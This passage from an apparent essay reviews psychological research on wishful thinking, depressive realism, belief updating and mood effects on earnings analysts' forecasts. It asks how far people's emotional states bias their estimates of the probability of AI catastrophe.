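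Good news about safety offers a clear test of the theory. A calm person who learns about a promising new safety method should lower her estimate of catastrophe, or at least not raise it. Someone in denial might raise it, because the danger has become easier to face. If engineers who had given very low estimates gave higher ones after reading about a method that worked, denial would be a good explanation.

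People can also protect a hopeful belief by avoiding information. Engelmann and colleagues cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, who tend to be optimistic about their chances and reluctant to take the test that would settle the matter. Avoiding the test keeps the evidence ambiguous, which makes wishful thinking easier. Engelmann and colleagues add that field data of this kind can't show whether wishful thinking caused the optimism.

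An AI engineer may similarly leave a worrying safety report unread. If she expects the report to raise her estimate, her estimate is already too low, because it should reflect what she expects to learn. But people leave reports unread for many reasons, such as thinking they are a waste of time. The survey of 111 AI experts found a link between low worry and little knowledge of safety research, which avoidance and lack of interest explain equally well.

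Reluctance to think about catastrophe doesn't always produce a low estimate. On an online forum, a man described his mind repeatedly "flinching away" as he tried to estimate the danger from AI, yet he gave a figure of 80% within 50 years. A week later he cut this to 20–40% because he realised he had been counting every future he dreaded as extinction.

### AI staff, investors and sceptics

Suppose an employee of an AI company puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Fear may have led her to deny the danger, or her shares and career may have influenced her belief without her feeling afraid. She may privately think the chance is 10% and say 1% in public, which is roughly what Coxon accuses executives of doing. Or she may have considered the arguments for a higher estimate and found them weak.

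There is some experimental evidence that financial interest biases predictions. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. "Farmers" earned more if the price was high, "Bakers" earned more if it was low, and both earned a bonus for accuracy. The Farmers predicted higher prices, and raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 didn't shrink the difference. However, Engelmann and colleagues report that a later replication attempt found the opposite tendency. Mayraz also describes mock legal disputes in which participants playing the plaintiff expected the judge to make a larger award than those playing the defendant did, even though they had a reason to predict accurately. The participants may simply have read the evidence for their own side more closely, and an AI employee who spends all day on her company's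 successes could do the same.

Outside the laboratory, beliefs and interests go together for other reasons too. Before the American election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl caution that such a link doesn't show that the preference came first. An investor may buy AI shares because she already thinks the danger is small. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may never apply to an AI company, or may resign from one. We would therefore expect low estimates among staff and investors even if money affected nobody's judgement. Financial interest can also favour high estimates, since people at AI safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is large.

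These explanations lead to different predictions. If shares are lowering an employee's estimate, it should rise after she sells them. If she is hiding her real opinion, she should give a higher figure in an anonymous survey. If she simply disagrees, she should be able to say which argument fails, and a good answer to her objection should change her mind. If she is in emotional denial, her estimate may stay at 1% in all three cases and change only when the danger becomes less frightening to think about. None of the experiments described here tested AI staff in these ways, so a low figure from someone with shares is a reason to check her arguments closely but doesn't show that she is in denial.

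Many sceptics have no financial stake in AI, and denial often explains their views poorly too. Someone who has never found the case for catastrophe convincing has no fear to relieve. In Engelmann and colleagues' data, more anxious participants tended to think slightly more wishfully, so denial is more likely in a person who used to lose sleep over AI and then stopped worrying without learning anything new. But successful denial would leave that person calm, and a critic who counts both anxiety and calm as signs of denial has made the accusation impossible to refute.

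### Calm people with high estimates

Some AI researchers say there is a 15% or even 40% chance that AI will destroy civilisation within decades, yet don't seem upset and don't change what they do. In an online discussion, one commenter guessed that such people are distressed when they first become convinced, look for something useful to do, find nothing, and build defences so that they can carry on. This is close to Witte's theory, except that the defence reduces the distress without changing the estimate. If the commenter is right, a researcher can be in denial emotionally and still give an honest estimate.

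Another commenter objected that AI researchers could leave the field, move to safety work or warn the public. Having these options weakens the idea that they are helpless, although a researcher may doubt that any of them would make a difference.

A person's behaviour can also be more hopeful than her stated beliefs. *Behaving Optimistically* describes five studies of uncertain events that participants couldn't control. The studies measured how people prepared rather than relying on what they said they expected, and the paper argues that wanting or dreading an outcome can bias those preparations. A researcher might sincerely estimate a 15% chance of AI catastrophe but plan her career and pension as if the chance were zero.

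But calm has many other causes. Fear fades with familiarity, so a person who was terrified in 2023 may hold the same belief in 2026 without feeling much. Some people are calm about everything, even their own deaths. Others are upset in private but composed at work. Several people in the discussion thought that constant dread leads to bad research and burnout, so a researcher who takes the danger seriously has a practical reason to keep her feelings in check. Feelings also respond only weakly to probability, so we can't say how much alarm a person who believes in a 15% chance of catastrophe should show.

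## Whether depressed people judge more accurately

Depressive realism is the hypothesis that depressed people see the world more clearly because they lack other people's comforting illusions. It comes from an experiment on a much narrower subject than the future of the world, but a researcher accused of giving a high estimate of AI catastrophe because she is depressed could cite it in her defense. If the hypothesis held for AI, her 40% would deserve more trust than a cheerful colleague's 2%.

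### The button and the light

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and a light that sometimes came on, then asked how much control it gave them over the light. They were testing the theory that depressed people underrate their influence on events, according to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* According to the online essay *Moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, they used a questionnaire to sort the students into 144 who were depressed and 144 who weren't.

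The true amount of control in such a task is the difference between two probabilities:

control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

Alloy and Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a light. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses the button, the button does nothing. In such cases, students who weren't depressed tended to think they had some control, especially when the light came on often or when they wanted it to. The depressed students mostly recognised that they had none. Alloy and Abramson summed this up as "sadder but wiser", and more than 2,000 later publications have cited their paper.

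The effect didn't hold under all conditions. In 1985 Victor Benassi and Heiki Mahler repeated the task with an observer in the room, and the depressed students claimed more control than the others did. When the light came on less often, the observed groups didn't reliably differ. A 1989 review by Keith Dobson and Renée-Louise Franche found evidence for depressive realism, but the evidence was weaker in studies that more closely resembled everyday life.

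*Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* (Venkatesh et al., 2018) describes one explanation for the original result. Msetfi and colleagues suggested that people who aren't depressed count the pauses between rounds as evidence. Suppose a student presses the button 20 times and leaves it alone 20 times, and the light comes on 15 times in each case. She has no control over the light. But if she also counts 40 pauses as times when she didn't press and saw no light, the light seems to come on in only 15 of 60 cases without a press. That is 25%, compared with 75% after a press, so the button seems to have a large effect. Depressed students may avoid this mistake because they spend the pauses dwelling on their troubles.

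There is also evidence that the illusion depends on how often people press. Someone who presses in nearly every round hardly ever sees what happens without a press, so someone who presses less often can learn more. Neither explanation is a reason to think that depressed people judge the danger from AI more accurately.

### How a low answer can look accurate

Depressed people could also do well on a task like this just by giving low ratings. A student who always says she has 10% control would be off by 10 percentage points when the true figure is zero and by 40 when it is 50%. A student whose ratings follow his actual control but are 20 points too high would be off by 20 in both cases. An experimenter who tested only buttons that had no effect would conclude that she was the better judge.

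This can't explain all of Alloy and Abramson's results, because their depressed students also judged fairly accurately when they had some control. But in a dissertation by Cobbs, patients with clinical depression judged their control no more accurately than other people did. Everyone overrated their control when it was low and underrated it when it was high, and they seemed to judge it by how often the light came on. After comparing this with earlier work on milder cases, Cobbs suggested that mildly depressed people might be more accurate than both healthy people and patients.

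The same problem arises with AI estimates, except that gloomier people tend to give higher numbers, not lower ones. Depressed people are less hopeful than others, but that doesn't show who is more accurate unless we already know roughly how likely a catastrophe is.

### The meta-analysis and the 2022 replication

Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies of depressive realism, covering 7,305 participants. They found that depressed people were slightly less positive than non-depressed people, by 0.07 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the depressed person would give the less positive answer about 52% of the time. McGuire-Snieckus (2014), in *Hope, optimism and delusion*, emphasises that both groups were too positive compared with reality, the depressed by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29.

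The difference between the groups also depended on how researchers measured accuracy. It was −0.15 in studies with no objective standard of what was true and −0.03 in studies that had one. Someone who rates her social skills as poor may be realistic or too harsh on herself, and a researcher can easily confuse the two without an independent measure of her skills.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, then registered their plans in advance and ran a new version of the button experiment with 246 online workers and 134 students. Don Moore of Berkeley, the Moore in this study, had no part in the meta-analysis. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press the button. In two conditions the button did nothing, and the light came on a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. In a third condition, participants had some control. To measure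 overconfidence, the researchers also had participants take an intelligence test and guess their scores.

Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control more realistically or were less overconfident. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* reports that online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result. The researchers suspected that anxiety might explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference.

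Alloy told a reporter that this wasn't a direct replication. The new team had asked participants about the light throughout the task instead of at the end, screened them for depression before the day of the experiment, and recreated only one of the four original experiments, which she said had the least robust findings. She also pointed out that the non-depressed participants hadn't shown the usual illusion of control. This is her best objection, because without that illusion there was nothing for depression to reduce. But it doesn't explain why the more depressed online workers did worse.

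The dispute matters less for AI estimates than it might seem. According to Jordan News, Alloy rejects the popular version of her idea, that depressed people generally see the world more accurately. She defends an effect that appears only under certain conditions, and nobody has shown that forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe meets those conditions.

### Predictions that came due

Forecasts resemble AI catastrophe estimates more closely than ratings of how much control a button gives, and researchers can check some forecasts within weeks. In *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events* (2006), Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis asked 153 people to estimate the probability of 40 events in their own lives over the next 30 days. A month later, participants reported which events had happened.

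People with many depressive symptoms were too pessimistic. Those with few symptoms were slightly too optimistic, though not by a statistically reliable amount. Those with mild symptoms showed no consistent bias. *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007) found a similar link between symptoms and pessimism.

A group can show no average bias even if its members predict badly, so the mildly depressed group isn't necessarily a case of depressive realism. If people without depression are slightly optimistic and pessimism increases steadily with depression, the average error must be zero at some level of depression, however scattered the individual predictions are. In this study, more depressive symptoms went with more pessimism and with less precise predictions of undesirable events.

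*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that followed 372 people with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. Joseph Maffly-Kipp, Daniel Strunk and colleagues asked them about 20 pleasant and 20 unpleasant events, such as receiving a gift or having a headache, in three surveys a month apart. The more depressed participants underestimated how likely pleasant events were, while the least depressed overestimated it. More depressed people were also less accurate about unpleasant events, but they didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate how likely those were.

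This result is a problem for critics, because AI catastrophe is an unpleasant event. Applied directly to AI, it suggests that depression makes estimates noisier but not higher on average. The wording of the question could change this. AI Impacts' general question required people to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes, so a depressed respondent who takes ten points from the good outcomes has to add them to other outcomes. A direct question about extinction doesn't require her to reassign points.

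Both studies relied on participants to report what had happened to them. Expectations can also affect events. A depressed person who thinks she is unlikely to take a holiday may never book one, which makes her prediction correct. Such cases would hide some of the pessimism about pleasant events, so the true bias may be larger than measured.

Researchers have rarely tested depressed people's judgment of events unrelated to their own lives. Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013) did so in *Depression and forecast accuracy*, asking participants for probabilities of outcomes in the 2010 football World Cup before and during the tournament. The more depressed participants were less accurate both times and on several measures.

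Most of the difference came from neglect of base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind usually happen. Depressed forecasters strayed further from these rates, especially for unlikely events. If weak teams win a certain kind of match 5% of the time, a forecast can be at most five points too low but much further too high, so large errors on unlikely events are mostly overestimates. This error isn't pessimism, because an unlikely win isn't bad news for everyone. If the same error carried over to AI, depressed forecasters would overestimate the chance of any unlikely outcome, whether catastrophe or paradise.

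Past tournaments supply the base rates for football, but people disagree about which past cases are relevant to AI, so a critic who accuses a forecaster of neglecting the base rate needs to say which one she should have used. The finding also comes from one study of one tournament. *The up side of being down*, a working paper on people who forecast company earnings online, starts from the opposite hypothesis, that mild and persistent depression curbs excessive optimism.

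### Revising after good and bad news

Depression might also affect how people change their estimates after learning something new. Psychologists usually study this with a belief-updating task. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues gave a version of it to 56 healthy and 54 depressed people in Britain (*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, 2022).

Participants read a short description of an event, imagined it happening to them, and had ten seconds to estimate the chance that it would happen in their lifetime. They then saw the average probability for someone like them. After going through many events, they estimated each one again. An average of 25% for some illness is good news to a woman who first estimated her chance at 40%, and bad news to one who first estimated 10%. The researchers measured how far participants' second estimates moved towards the average.

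Earlier experiments had found that healthy people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad, while depressed people revise them about equally. Hobbs and colleagues ran the first independent replication of the finding on depression. For unpleasant events, healthy participants revised their estimates by 12.5 percentage points after good news and 8.0 after bad, compared with 10.5 and 11.3 for depressed participants. But depressed participants had larger errors to correct after good news. Relative to the size of their errors, they revised their estimates more after bad news than after good, which is a pessimistic bias rather than realism.

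The first estimates are just as informative. The population averages below are approximations calculated from the estimates and errors that Hobbs and colleagues report.

| Events | Population average | Healthy group's first estimate | Depressed group's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | about 31% | 36% | 45% |
| Pleasant | about 24% | 41% | 33% |

Both groups overestimated pleasant and unpleasant events. The depressed group was closer to the averages for pleasant events but further from them for unpleasant ones. A researcher who asked only about pleasant events could therefore have concluded that depressed people were more realistic, while asking only about unpleasant events could have led to the opposite conclusion.

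The gap between 36% and 45% is about 0.37 on the log-odds scale. A shift of that size would raise an AI catastrophe estimate from 10% to about 14%. But the true rates for individuals may differ from the population averages. The depressed participants were less likely to have a job, a partner or a home of their own, so some misfortunes may really have been more probable for them.

### The statistical dispute

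The belief-updating task may not measure optimism. Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that a flaw in its design could make rational people look optimistic. The classic task asks people to estimate their own risk but not the average risk, and a person's own risk can differ from the average for good reasons.

Suppose a man thinks the average risk of a disease is 30% and puts his own at 20%, because nobody in his family has had it. He then learns that the average is 25%. The researchers classify this as bad news, since 25% is higher than his 20%. But the disease is less common than he thought, so he sensibly lowers his own estimate to 17%. The researchers then score him as ignoring bad news.

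Researchers can test whether such artefacts explain the results by also asking about pleasant events. If people really prefer good news, they should revise their estimates more when a disease proves rarer than they thought and when a pleasant event proves more common. Shah and colleagues found that healthy people revised more after bad news about pleasant events. Defenders of the task objected that some of the events, such as going to a favourite restaurant, were too common and that the probabilities were invented. Using a subset of the events, they found optimism for both pleasant and unpleasant ones.

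Hobbs and colleagues' results don't settle the matter. Their healthy participants changed their estimates for pleasant events by 7.8 points whether the news was good or bad. But when the researchers adjusted for the size of the initial errors, both groups favoured good news about pleasant events. More than half of each group doubted that the averages were accurate, and the difference between the groups on unpleasant events was larger among participants who didn't doubt them.

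Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people to estimate both their own risk and that of someone from a similar background, as patients with treatment-resistant depression did in *Evaluation of Early Ketamine Effects on Belief-Updating Biases*. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the patients at first revised their estimates about equally after good and bad news, but after a single infusion of ketamine they revised more after good news. This fits the idea that a depressive state affects how people revise their estimates, although a drug can change much besides mood.

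### A gloomy start or a gloomy response

A forecaster's estimate can be high because she started high or because she gives bad news too much weight. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* (Gagne, Agai and colleagues, 2022) separated these possibilities in a study of Berkeley undergraduates.

Each student wrote a profile for an imaginary internship, and other students chose whom they would rather work with from pairs of profiles. Students then estimated the probability that they were in the more popular half. They saw 20 results, ten in which someone had chosen them and ten in which someone had chosen a rival, and gave a new estimate after each. The model that fitted their answers best was:

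new belief = old belief + *η* × (*b* × *X* − old belief)

*X* is 1 if the student was chosen and 0 otherwise, and *η* is how quickly she learns. A *b* below 1 means she gives good news too little weight. If her belief is 50%, *η* is 0.1 and *b* is 1, a success raises her belief to 55% and a failure lowers it to 45%. If *b* is 0.8, a failure still lowers it to 45%, but a success raises it only to 53%.

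Gagne and colleagues used questionnaires to separate symptoms specific to depression from those specific to anxiety. Students with more depression-specific symptoms started with lower beliefs (a correlation of −0.33) but revised them normally. Students with more anxiety-specific symptoms did not start with lower beliefs, but they gave bad news more weight.

This may explain part of what Hobbs and colleagues found, because their depressed participants were also more anxious than the healthy group, averaging 13.4 on a standard anxiety scale compared with 1.8. The apparent effect of depression on revision could have been an effect of anxiety. However, Gagne and colleagues' sample was small, and the students were judging their own popularity.

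For AI, the two biases would behave differently over time. Suppose a researcher reads ten encouraging and ten worrying reports about AI safety. An unbiased reader who multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5 after each worrying report and divides them by 1.5 after each encouraging one would start and finish at 5%. A depressed researcher who starts at 7% and revises in the same way would finish at 7%. An anxious researcher who starts at 5% but gives encouraging reports half their proper weight, dividing the odds by about 1.22 instead of 1.5, would finish at about 29%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a small bias in revising can matter more than a larger one at the start, particularly for someone who reads about AI every day.

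### Pessimism as a stable trait

In *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) developed a short questionnaire to measure how pessimistic people's expectations are. People rate 12 pleasant and 12 unpleasant events on a seven-step scale from "Would never happen to me" to "Would definitely happen to me". The score is the average rating for unpleasant events minus the average for pleasant ones.

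Booth and colleagues tested the measure on Turkish-speaking university students. In the first sample of students, which numbered 228, scores correlated at 0.66 with depressive symptoms and 0.44 with anxious ones. But the researchers had picked the 24 events from a list of 127 partly for their correlation with symptoms, which inflates such figures. In a new sample of 170, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.34. Scores taken about a month apart correlated at 0.88, so the measure seems to capture a lasting outlook more than a passing mood. Averaging a person's estimates over several days wouldn't remove such a bias.

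People's answers about different events were also correlated. A single factor accounted for about 40% of the variation in each set, which resembles the general factor of doom that Heninger suspected among people who work on AI alignment. Some people do seem to be generally pessimistic, at least about personal events.

Despite its name, the measure can't show that anyone is biased, because nobody checks whether the events happen. Some of the events, such as feeling inferior to others or lacking energy and enthusiasm, are close to being symptoms of depression, so a depressed student who expects to feel inferior is probably right. Booth and colleagues chose a scale without numbers because earlier research had found less pessimism when people gave numerical probabilities. AI catastrophe estimates are numerical, so the correlations may overstate how much depression affects them.

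### What this means for AI estimates

None of this is a reason to trust an estimate more because the forecaster is depressed. There is better evidence that people with serious depression are too pessimistic about their own lives, but it supports critics only to a limited extent. The shift in first estimates that Hobbs and colleagues found is far too small to turn an estimate of 5% into 50%. People with few symptoms aren't a neutral standard either, since they overestimated pleasant events in the study Dolan describes. A reader who corrects only the depressed forecaster's estimate may leave an equally large error in a cheerful forecaster's.

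Most of the evidence also concerns people's judgements about themselves. Depressed people often have a low opinion of themselves and, according to *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression*, tend to seek out unfavourable judgements that confirm it. A woman who thinks she is worthless has a reason, however mistaken, to expect employers to reject her, but not to expect AI companies to lose control of their systems. The World Cup study avoids this problem, but football fans don't usually spend years studying the arguments for a particular result, as some people who estimate AI risk do.

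Distress about AI also differs from clinical depression. Hobbs and colleagues' depressed group had moderately severe to severe symptoms, and 41% were taking antidepressants. A researcher may lose sleep over AI and still enjoy her work, like herself and look forward to the weekend. She could score high for depression on questionnaires about sleep and concentration, and the score wouldn't show that her distress has a single cause.

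Asking her for predictions about her own life could help tell these states apart. If depression is making her gloomy, she should also underestimate the chance of seeing friends or receiving a gift next month, and she can find out whether she did. The events would have to be soon, because a 30-year-old who sincerely puts the chance of human extinction at 50% will think something like a wonderful 90th birthday, which is on Booth and colleagues' list, unlikely however cheerful she is.

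## What bad moods do to professional forecasters

Company-earnings analysts constantly make predictions about events outside their own lives. Most of them work for brokerage firms, where they estimate a company's profit per share for a coming quarter or year. The company later announces the actual figure, so researchers can see whether each forecast was too high or too low.

Analysts also provide something close to an experiment. In the University of Minnesota's *Unpleasant weathers impact financial markets*, the business-school professor Joshua Madsen points out that analysts who follow the same company typically work in different parts of the country, so they often read the same announcement in different weather. If those under grey skies give lower forecasts, the company's prospects can't explain the difference. The comparison separates mood from information much as showing people a sad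 film does in the laboratory, except that analysts are experts answering questions in their own field. The main weakness is that researchers infer a bad mood from the weather, the season or a tragedy in the news instead of asking the analysts how they feel.

### Attacks and mass shootings

Cuculiza and colleagues (2021), in *Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts*, studied analysts' forecasts after 91 terrorist attacks and mass shootings in the United States between 1994 and 2016. They counted analysts as affected if they worked within 100 miles of an attack. They compared the forecasts these analysts made over the next 30 days with the consensus, which combines the forecasts of all the analysts who follow a company.

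Affected analysts were 8.7% more likely to issue a pessimistic forecast, according to Warwick Business School. If half of all forecasts normally fall below the consensus, an 8.7% increase would raise that share to about 54%, so most of the affected analysts who gave a low forecast would have done so anyway. The effect was stronger for analysts closer to the attack and for those in places with little crime, where a shooting is presumably more of a shock. The increase was 9.2% in states with low murder rates.

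An attack might also give local analysts better information. If people nearby stop travelling and shopping, an analyst who lives there may notice before colleagues elsewhere do, which would justify her lower forecast. The best evidence against this explanation comes from anniversaries. Affected analysts were 8.1% more likely to be pessimistic around the first anniversary of a local attack, and were still more pessimistic than others around the second, but not the third. An anniversary reminds people of the attack but gives them no new information about a company's sales. It is a little surprising, though, that a reminder a year later had nearly the same effect as the attack itself.

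Constantinos Antoniou, one of the researchers, attributes the pessimism to emotions such as sadness, fear and anxiety. It's impossible to tell from the forecasts which of these mattered. Many people near an attack must also have felt angry, and if anger made them more hopeful, as it did in the September 11 experiment, the other emotions outweighed it.

### Holidays and disasters

Chang and Hsu (2016), in *Mood and Analyst Optimism and Accuracy*, a working paper, looked at good moods as well as bad ones. They used about two million forecasts of American companies' annual earnings, published between 1983 and 2014, and scored each one like this:

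optimism = 100 × (forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share) / share price

Error is the optimism figure without its plus or minus sign. Optimism averaged 0.72% of the share price, and error averaged 1.84%. For a $50 share, analysts overestimated annual earnings by an average of 36 cents and missed in one direction or the other by an average of 92 cents.

Chang and Hsu assumed that analysts are cheerful in the weeks that end with Thanksgiving, Christmas or New Year's Day, and sad just after a disaster that kills at least 100 people. They left out acts of terrorism and disasters that caused great economic damage, because these might give analysts good reason to expect lower profits.

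| When the forecast came out | Change in optimism (percentage points) | Change in error, with optimism held constant (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday week | +0.12 | +0.34 |
| Day of a disaster or the five days after | −0.07 to −0.12 | −0.19 |

Analysts were more optimistic and less accurate in holiday weeks, and less optimistic and more accurate after disasters. The changes in optimism were small, at most 6 cents on a $50 share.

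Holidays also distract people, which could make their forecasts worse even if mood had no effect. Chang and Hsu checked whether analysts responded to less of the news in holiday weeks and found that the number of forecasts rose and fell with the number of news items as much as usual. But an analyst can respond to every item and still read each one hastily. During recessions, holiday weeks had the opposite effect, lowering optimism by 0.65 percentage points. Chang and Hsu had predicted something like this because they thought holidays frustrate people when times are hard. But because their theory can attribute both higher and lower forecasts to holiday mood, it is difficult to refute.

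They also tried to compare people whom the same disaster would affect differently. After major disasters in China, optimism fell by 0.28 points among analysts with Chinese surnames and by 0.05 among other analysts. The first figure was only borderline significant, because analysts with Chinese surnames made up about 4% of the total, and a surname only roughly indicates who is grieving.

### Weather, winter and smog

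Most studies of milder influences link unpleasant surroundings to lower forecasts. DeHaan and colleagues (2017), in *Do weather induced moods affect processing earnings news*, found that after the same earnings announcement, analysts in bad weather were more pessimistic than analysts in good weather. They also responded more slowly or not at all. Sunshine seems to have the opposite effect on company managers. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Does sunshine affect the decision making of top corporate executives?* (2021), they tend to overstate future earnings more when the weather has been sunny just before they publish a forecast.

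Studies disagree about whether seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes with the shorter days of autumn and winter, makes financial analysts' forecasts more or less accurate. Dolvin, Pyles and Wu (2009), in *Analysts Get SAD Too*, found that analysts were still too optimistic in the dark months but less so than usual, especially in northern states. Chang and Hsu report that in that study optimism fell and accuracy improved by the same amount, 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. But Lo and Wu (2018), in *The Impact of Seasonal Affective Disorder on Financial Analysts*, found that analysts' quarterly forecasts were more pessimistic and less precise in the autumn. In UBC's *The stock market gets SAD in winter too* (2017), Lo says that analysts lower their forecasts more in the autumn than in other seasons. The same analysts tended to do this year after year, which fits a disorder that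 affects some people and not others.

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of air pollution in China. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange requires companies to disclose who visits them and when. *Air Pollution, Affect, and Forecasting Bias* (Dong, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) matched 1,642 visits by analysts between 2009 and 2015 to the air quality in the city that day, and then to 3,824 forecasts that the analysts published within 15 days. Moving from good air to severe pollution lowered forecasts by more than 1% of the share price, about half of the average overestimate of 2.05%. That is an extreme change, however, and an increase of one standard deviation in pollution lowered forecasts by only 0.17% of the share price.

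Several details suggest that mood was responsible. Pollution five to ten days before or after the visit made no difference. The effect was strongest in forecasts published within days of the visit and was no longer statistically reliable over a month. It came mainly from long-range forecasts, which require more guesswork, and from analysts visiting places dirtier than their own city. Managers didn't sound gloomier on polluted days, so the analysts weren't just picking up their hosts' pessimism.

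The effect also disappeared when analysts from rival brokerages visited on the same day, but not when the other visitors came from the same firm. Dong and colleagues suggest that outsiders bring a different perspective, though they call this speculative. They found no sign that experience, a high reputation or past accuracy protected analysts from the effect, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule this out.

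Unlike deHaan and colleagues, they found no effect of sunshine or any other weather. Severe smog may have mattered more than cloud. Their findings conflict more sharply with *Air Pollution and Analyst Information Production*, in which Li, Luo and Soderstrom looked at pollution where analysts were working when a company announced its earnings. Analysts in the worst air were 14% less likely to revise their forecasts within two days and, when they did, 4% less likely to make them more accurate. They were also less likely to issue boldly negative forecasts, which is hard to explain if pollution simply makes people pessimistic. Li and colleagues think pollution makes analysts less able or willing to work through new information, so they stay closer to earlier forecasts.

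### When pessimism makes a forecast better

A bad mood could make an analyst's forecasts more accurate because they are usually too high. If she would have overestimated earnings by 36 cents and the mood lowers her forecast by 6 cents, she overestimates by only 30. Her forecast improves because the two errors partly cancel, even though she has learned nothing new about the company.

This is probably only part of what happened in Chang and Hsu's data. The table shows the changes in error that remain after allowing for changes in optimism. Without that allowance, the rise in error in holiday weeks was about 0.41 points instead of 0.34, so added optimism accounts for only about a sixth of it. Chang and Hsu explain the rest by the theory that unhappy people examine details more carefully. The studies by Lo and Wu and by Li and colleagues count against that explanation, since the analysts in them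 did worse.

The typical forecast also had little optimism to offset. Average optimism was 0.72%, but the median was 0.019%, or about one cent on a $50 share. A minority of forecasts that were much too high pulled up the average. Lowering every forecast by 6 cents would improve those but worsen nearly all the forecasts that were already too low.

*The up side of being down*, a study of amateur and professional forecasters on the website Estimize, fits the idea of cancellation better. It compares their errors with the share of Americans who told Gallup that a doctor or nurse had diagnosed them with depression. When that share was one standard deviation higher, errors were about 3% smaller, and the improvement came from smaller errors in forecasts that were too optimistic. But because nobody asked the forecasters whether they were depressed, the study can't show that depressed forecasters did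 better than others, and it adds little to the case for depressive realism.

The effect of better information can also be mistaken for the effect of a helpful mood. Faralli (2024), in *What Drives Beliefs about Climate Risks?*, found that American analysts made more accurate forecasts after living through extreme weather. The gain was larger for companies physically exposed to such weather, especially when the analyst had experienced the same kind of event the company was exposed to. Sadness should have affected forecasts for all companies alike, so these analysts had probably learned something about the risk.

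Even where mood alone is at work, it improves an estimate only under certain conditions. Let *b* be the error in a person's log-odds before the mood affects her, and *d* the shift that the mood causes. Her new error is *b* + *d*, which is smaller than the old one if

|*b* + *d*| < |*b*|

This holds only if *d* is in the opposite direction to *b* and less than twice its size. A larger shift overshoots the right answer by more than the original error.

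Suppose the right probability of AI catastrophe on present evidence is 10%, and a researcher would say 5% when calm. Her log-odds are then 0.75 too low.

| Shift in log-odds | New estimate | Distance from 10% in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.75 |
| +0.5 | 8% | 0.25 |
| +0.75 | 10% | 0 |
| +1.5 | 19% | 0.75 |
| +2.0 | 28% | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 3% | 1.25 |

If a forecaster says 5% when the correct figure is 10%, an upward shift of 0.5 in log-odds removes two thirds of her error. A shift of about 1.5 makes her estimate as much too high as it was too low, and any larger shift makes her less accurate than she was. The exact limit depends on how error is measured. In percentage points, the limit is an estimate of 15%, which she reaches with a shift of only 1.2 in log-odds.

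By the rough conversions in earlier sections, induced fear adds about 0.65 to the log-odds and an anxiety disorder adds about 1.4. Either would move this researcher's estimate closer to the truth on the log-odds scale than it was when she was calm, though the anxiety disorder would make it only slightly closer.

### Applying the rule to AI

Gloom lowers analysts' profit forecasts but would be expected to raise AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe. That difference is easy to allow for, but a lack of data is a harder problem. Comparisons of millions of forecasts with actual earnings show that analysts are too optimistic on average, and no comparable data exist for AI catastrophe.

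When distress moves the researcher's estimate from 5% to 8%, it makes her more accurate if the right probability is above 6.3%, the halfway point on the log-odds scale, and less accurate if it is below. Someone who says that fear has made her estimate worse is therefore assuming that the right probability is below 6.3%, and someone who says fear has improved it is assuming the opposite. Their disagreement is about the probability of catastrophe, so even good evidence about her mood can't settle it.

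The same mood can also make one forecaster more accurate and another less accurate. Suppose the right probability is 10% and alarming news adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds. A researcher at 5% moves to about 8%, which is closer to the right answer, while a colleague at 20% moves to about 29%, which is further from it.

The analysts' optimism doesn't show that calm people underestimate dangers in general, because analysts have particular reasons to be optimistic. Favourable forecasts help them keep their access to a company's managers. Dong and colleagues warn that an optimistic forecast may therefore be sensible, so removing the optimism isn't necessarily an improvement. Among people who work on AI, financial interests can favour either low or high estimates.

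The analysts' forecasts do show that mood can affect paid experts working on their own subject, and they give a rough idea of how much. In the Chinese data, a day that was one standard deviation more polluted than average lowered forecast optimism by about 0.05 standard deviations, and an extreme worsening in pollution lowered it by about 0.3. If researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, as assumed earlier, equivalent shifts would raise a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe to about 5.5% and 9%, respectively. The comparison is loose, because much of the spread among earnings forecasts comes from surprises in companies' profits rather than differences of opinion.

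These figures could understate how much mood affects AI forecasts. Earnings analysts mostly look a few months or years ahead, and pollution affected their longer-term forecasts much more. They also get regular feedback on their forecasts, which AI researchers lack. The events that upset the analysts were mostly mild or distant, such as a smoggy afternoon or a disaster in another state, and none of the studies followed an analyst through months of dread.

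They could also be too high, because an analyst has to keep producing new numbers, while an AI researcher can repeat an old one. If exhausted researchers behave like the analysts Li and colleagues studied, distress may mainly stop them from revising their estimates. A researcher who gave 10% in 2023 and has since been too worn down to work through the evidence might still say 10% in 2026, whichever way the evidence has moved.

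## Whether distress causes high estimates or high estimates cause distress

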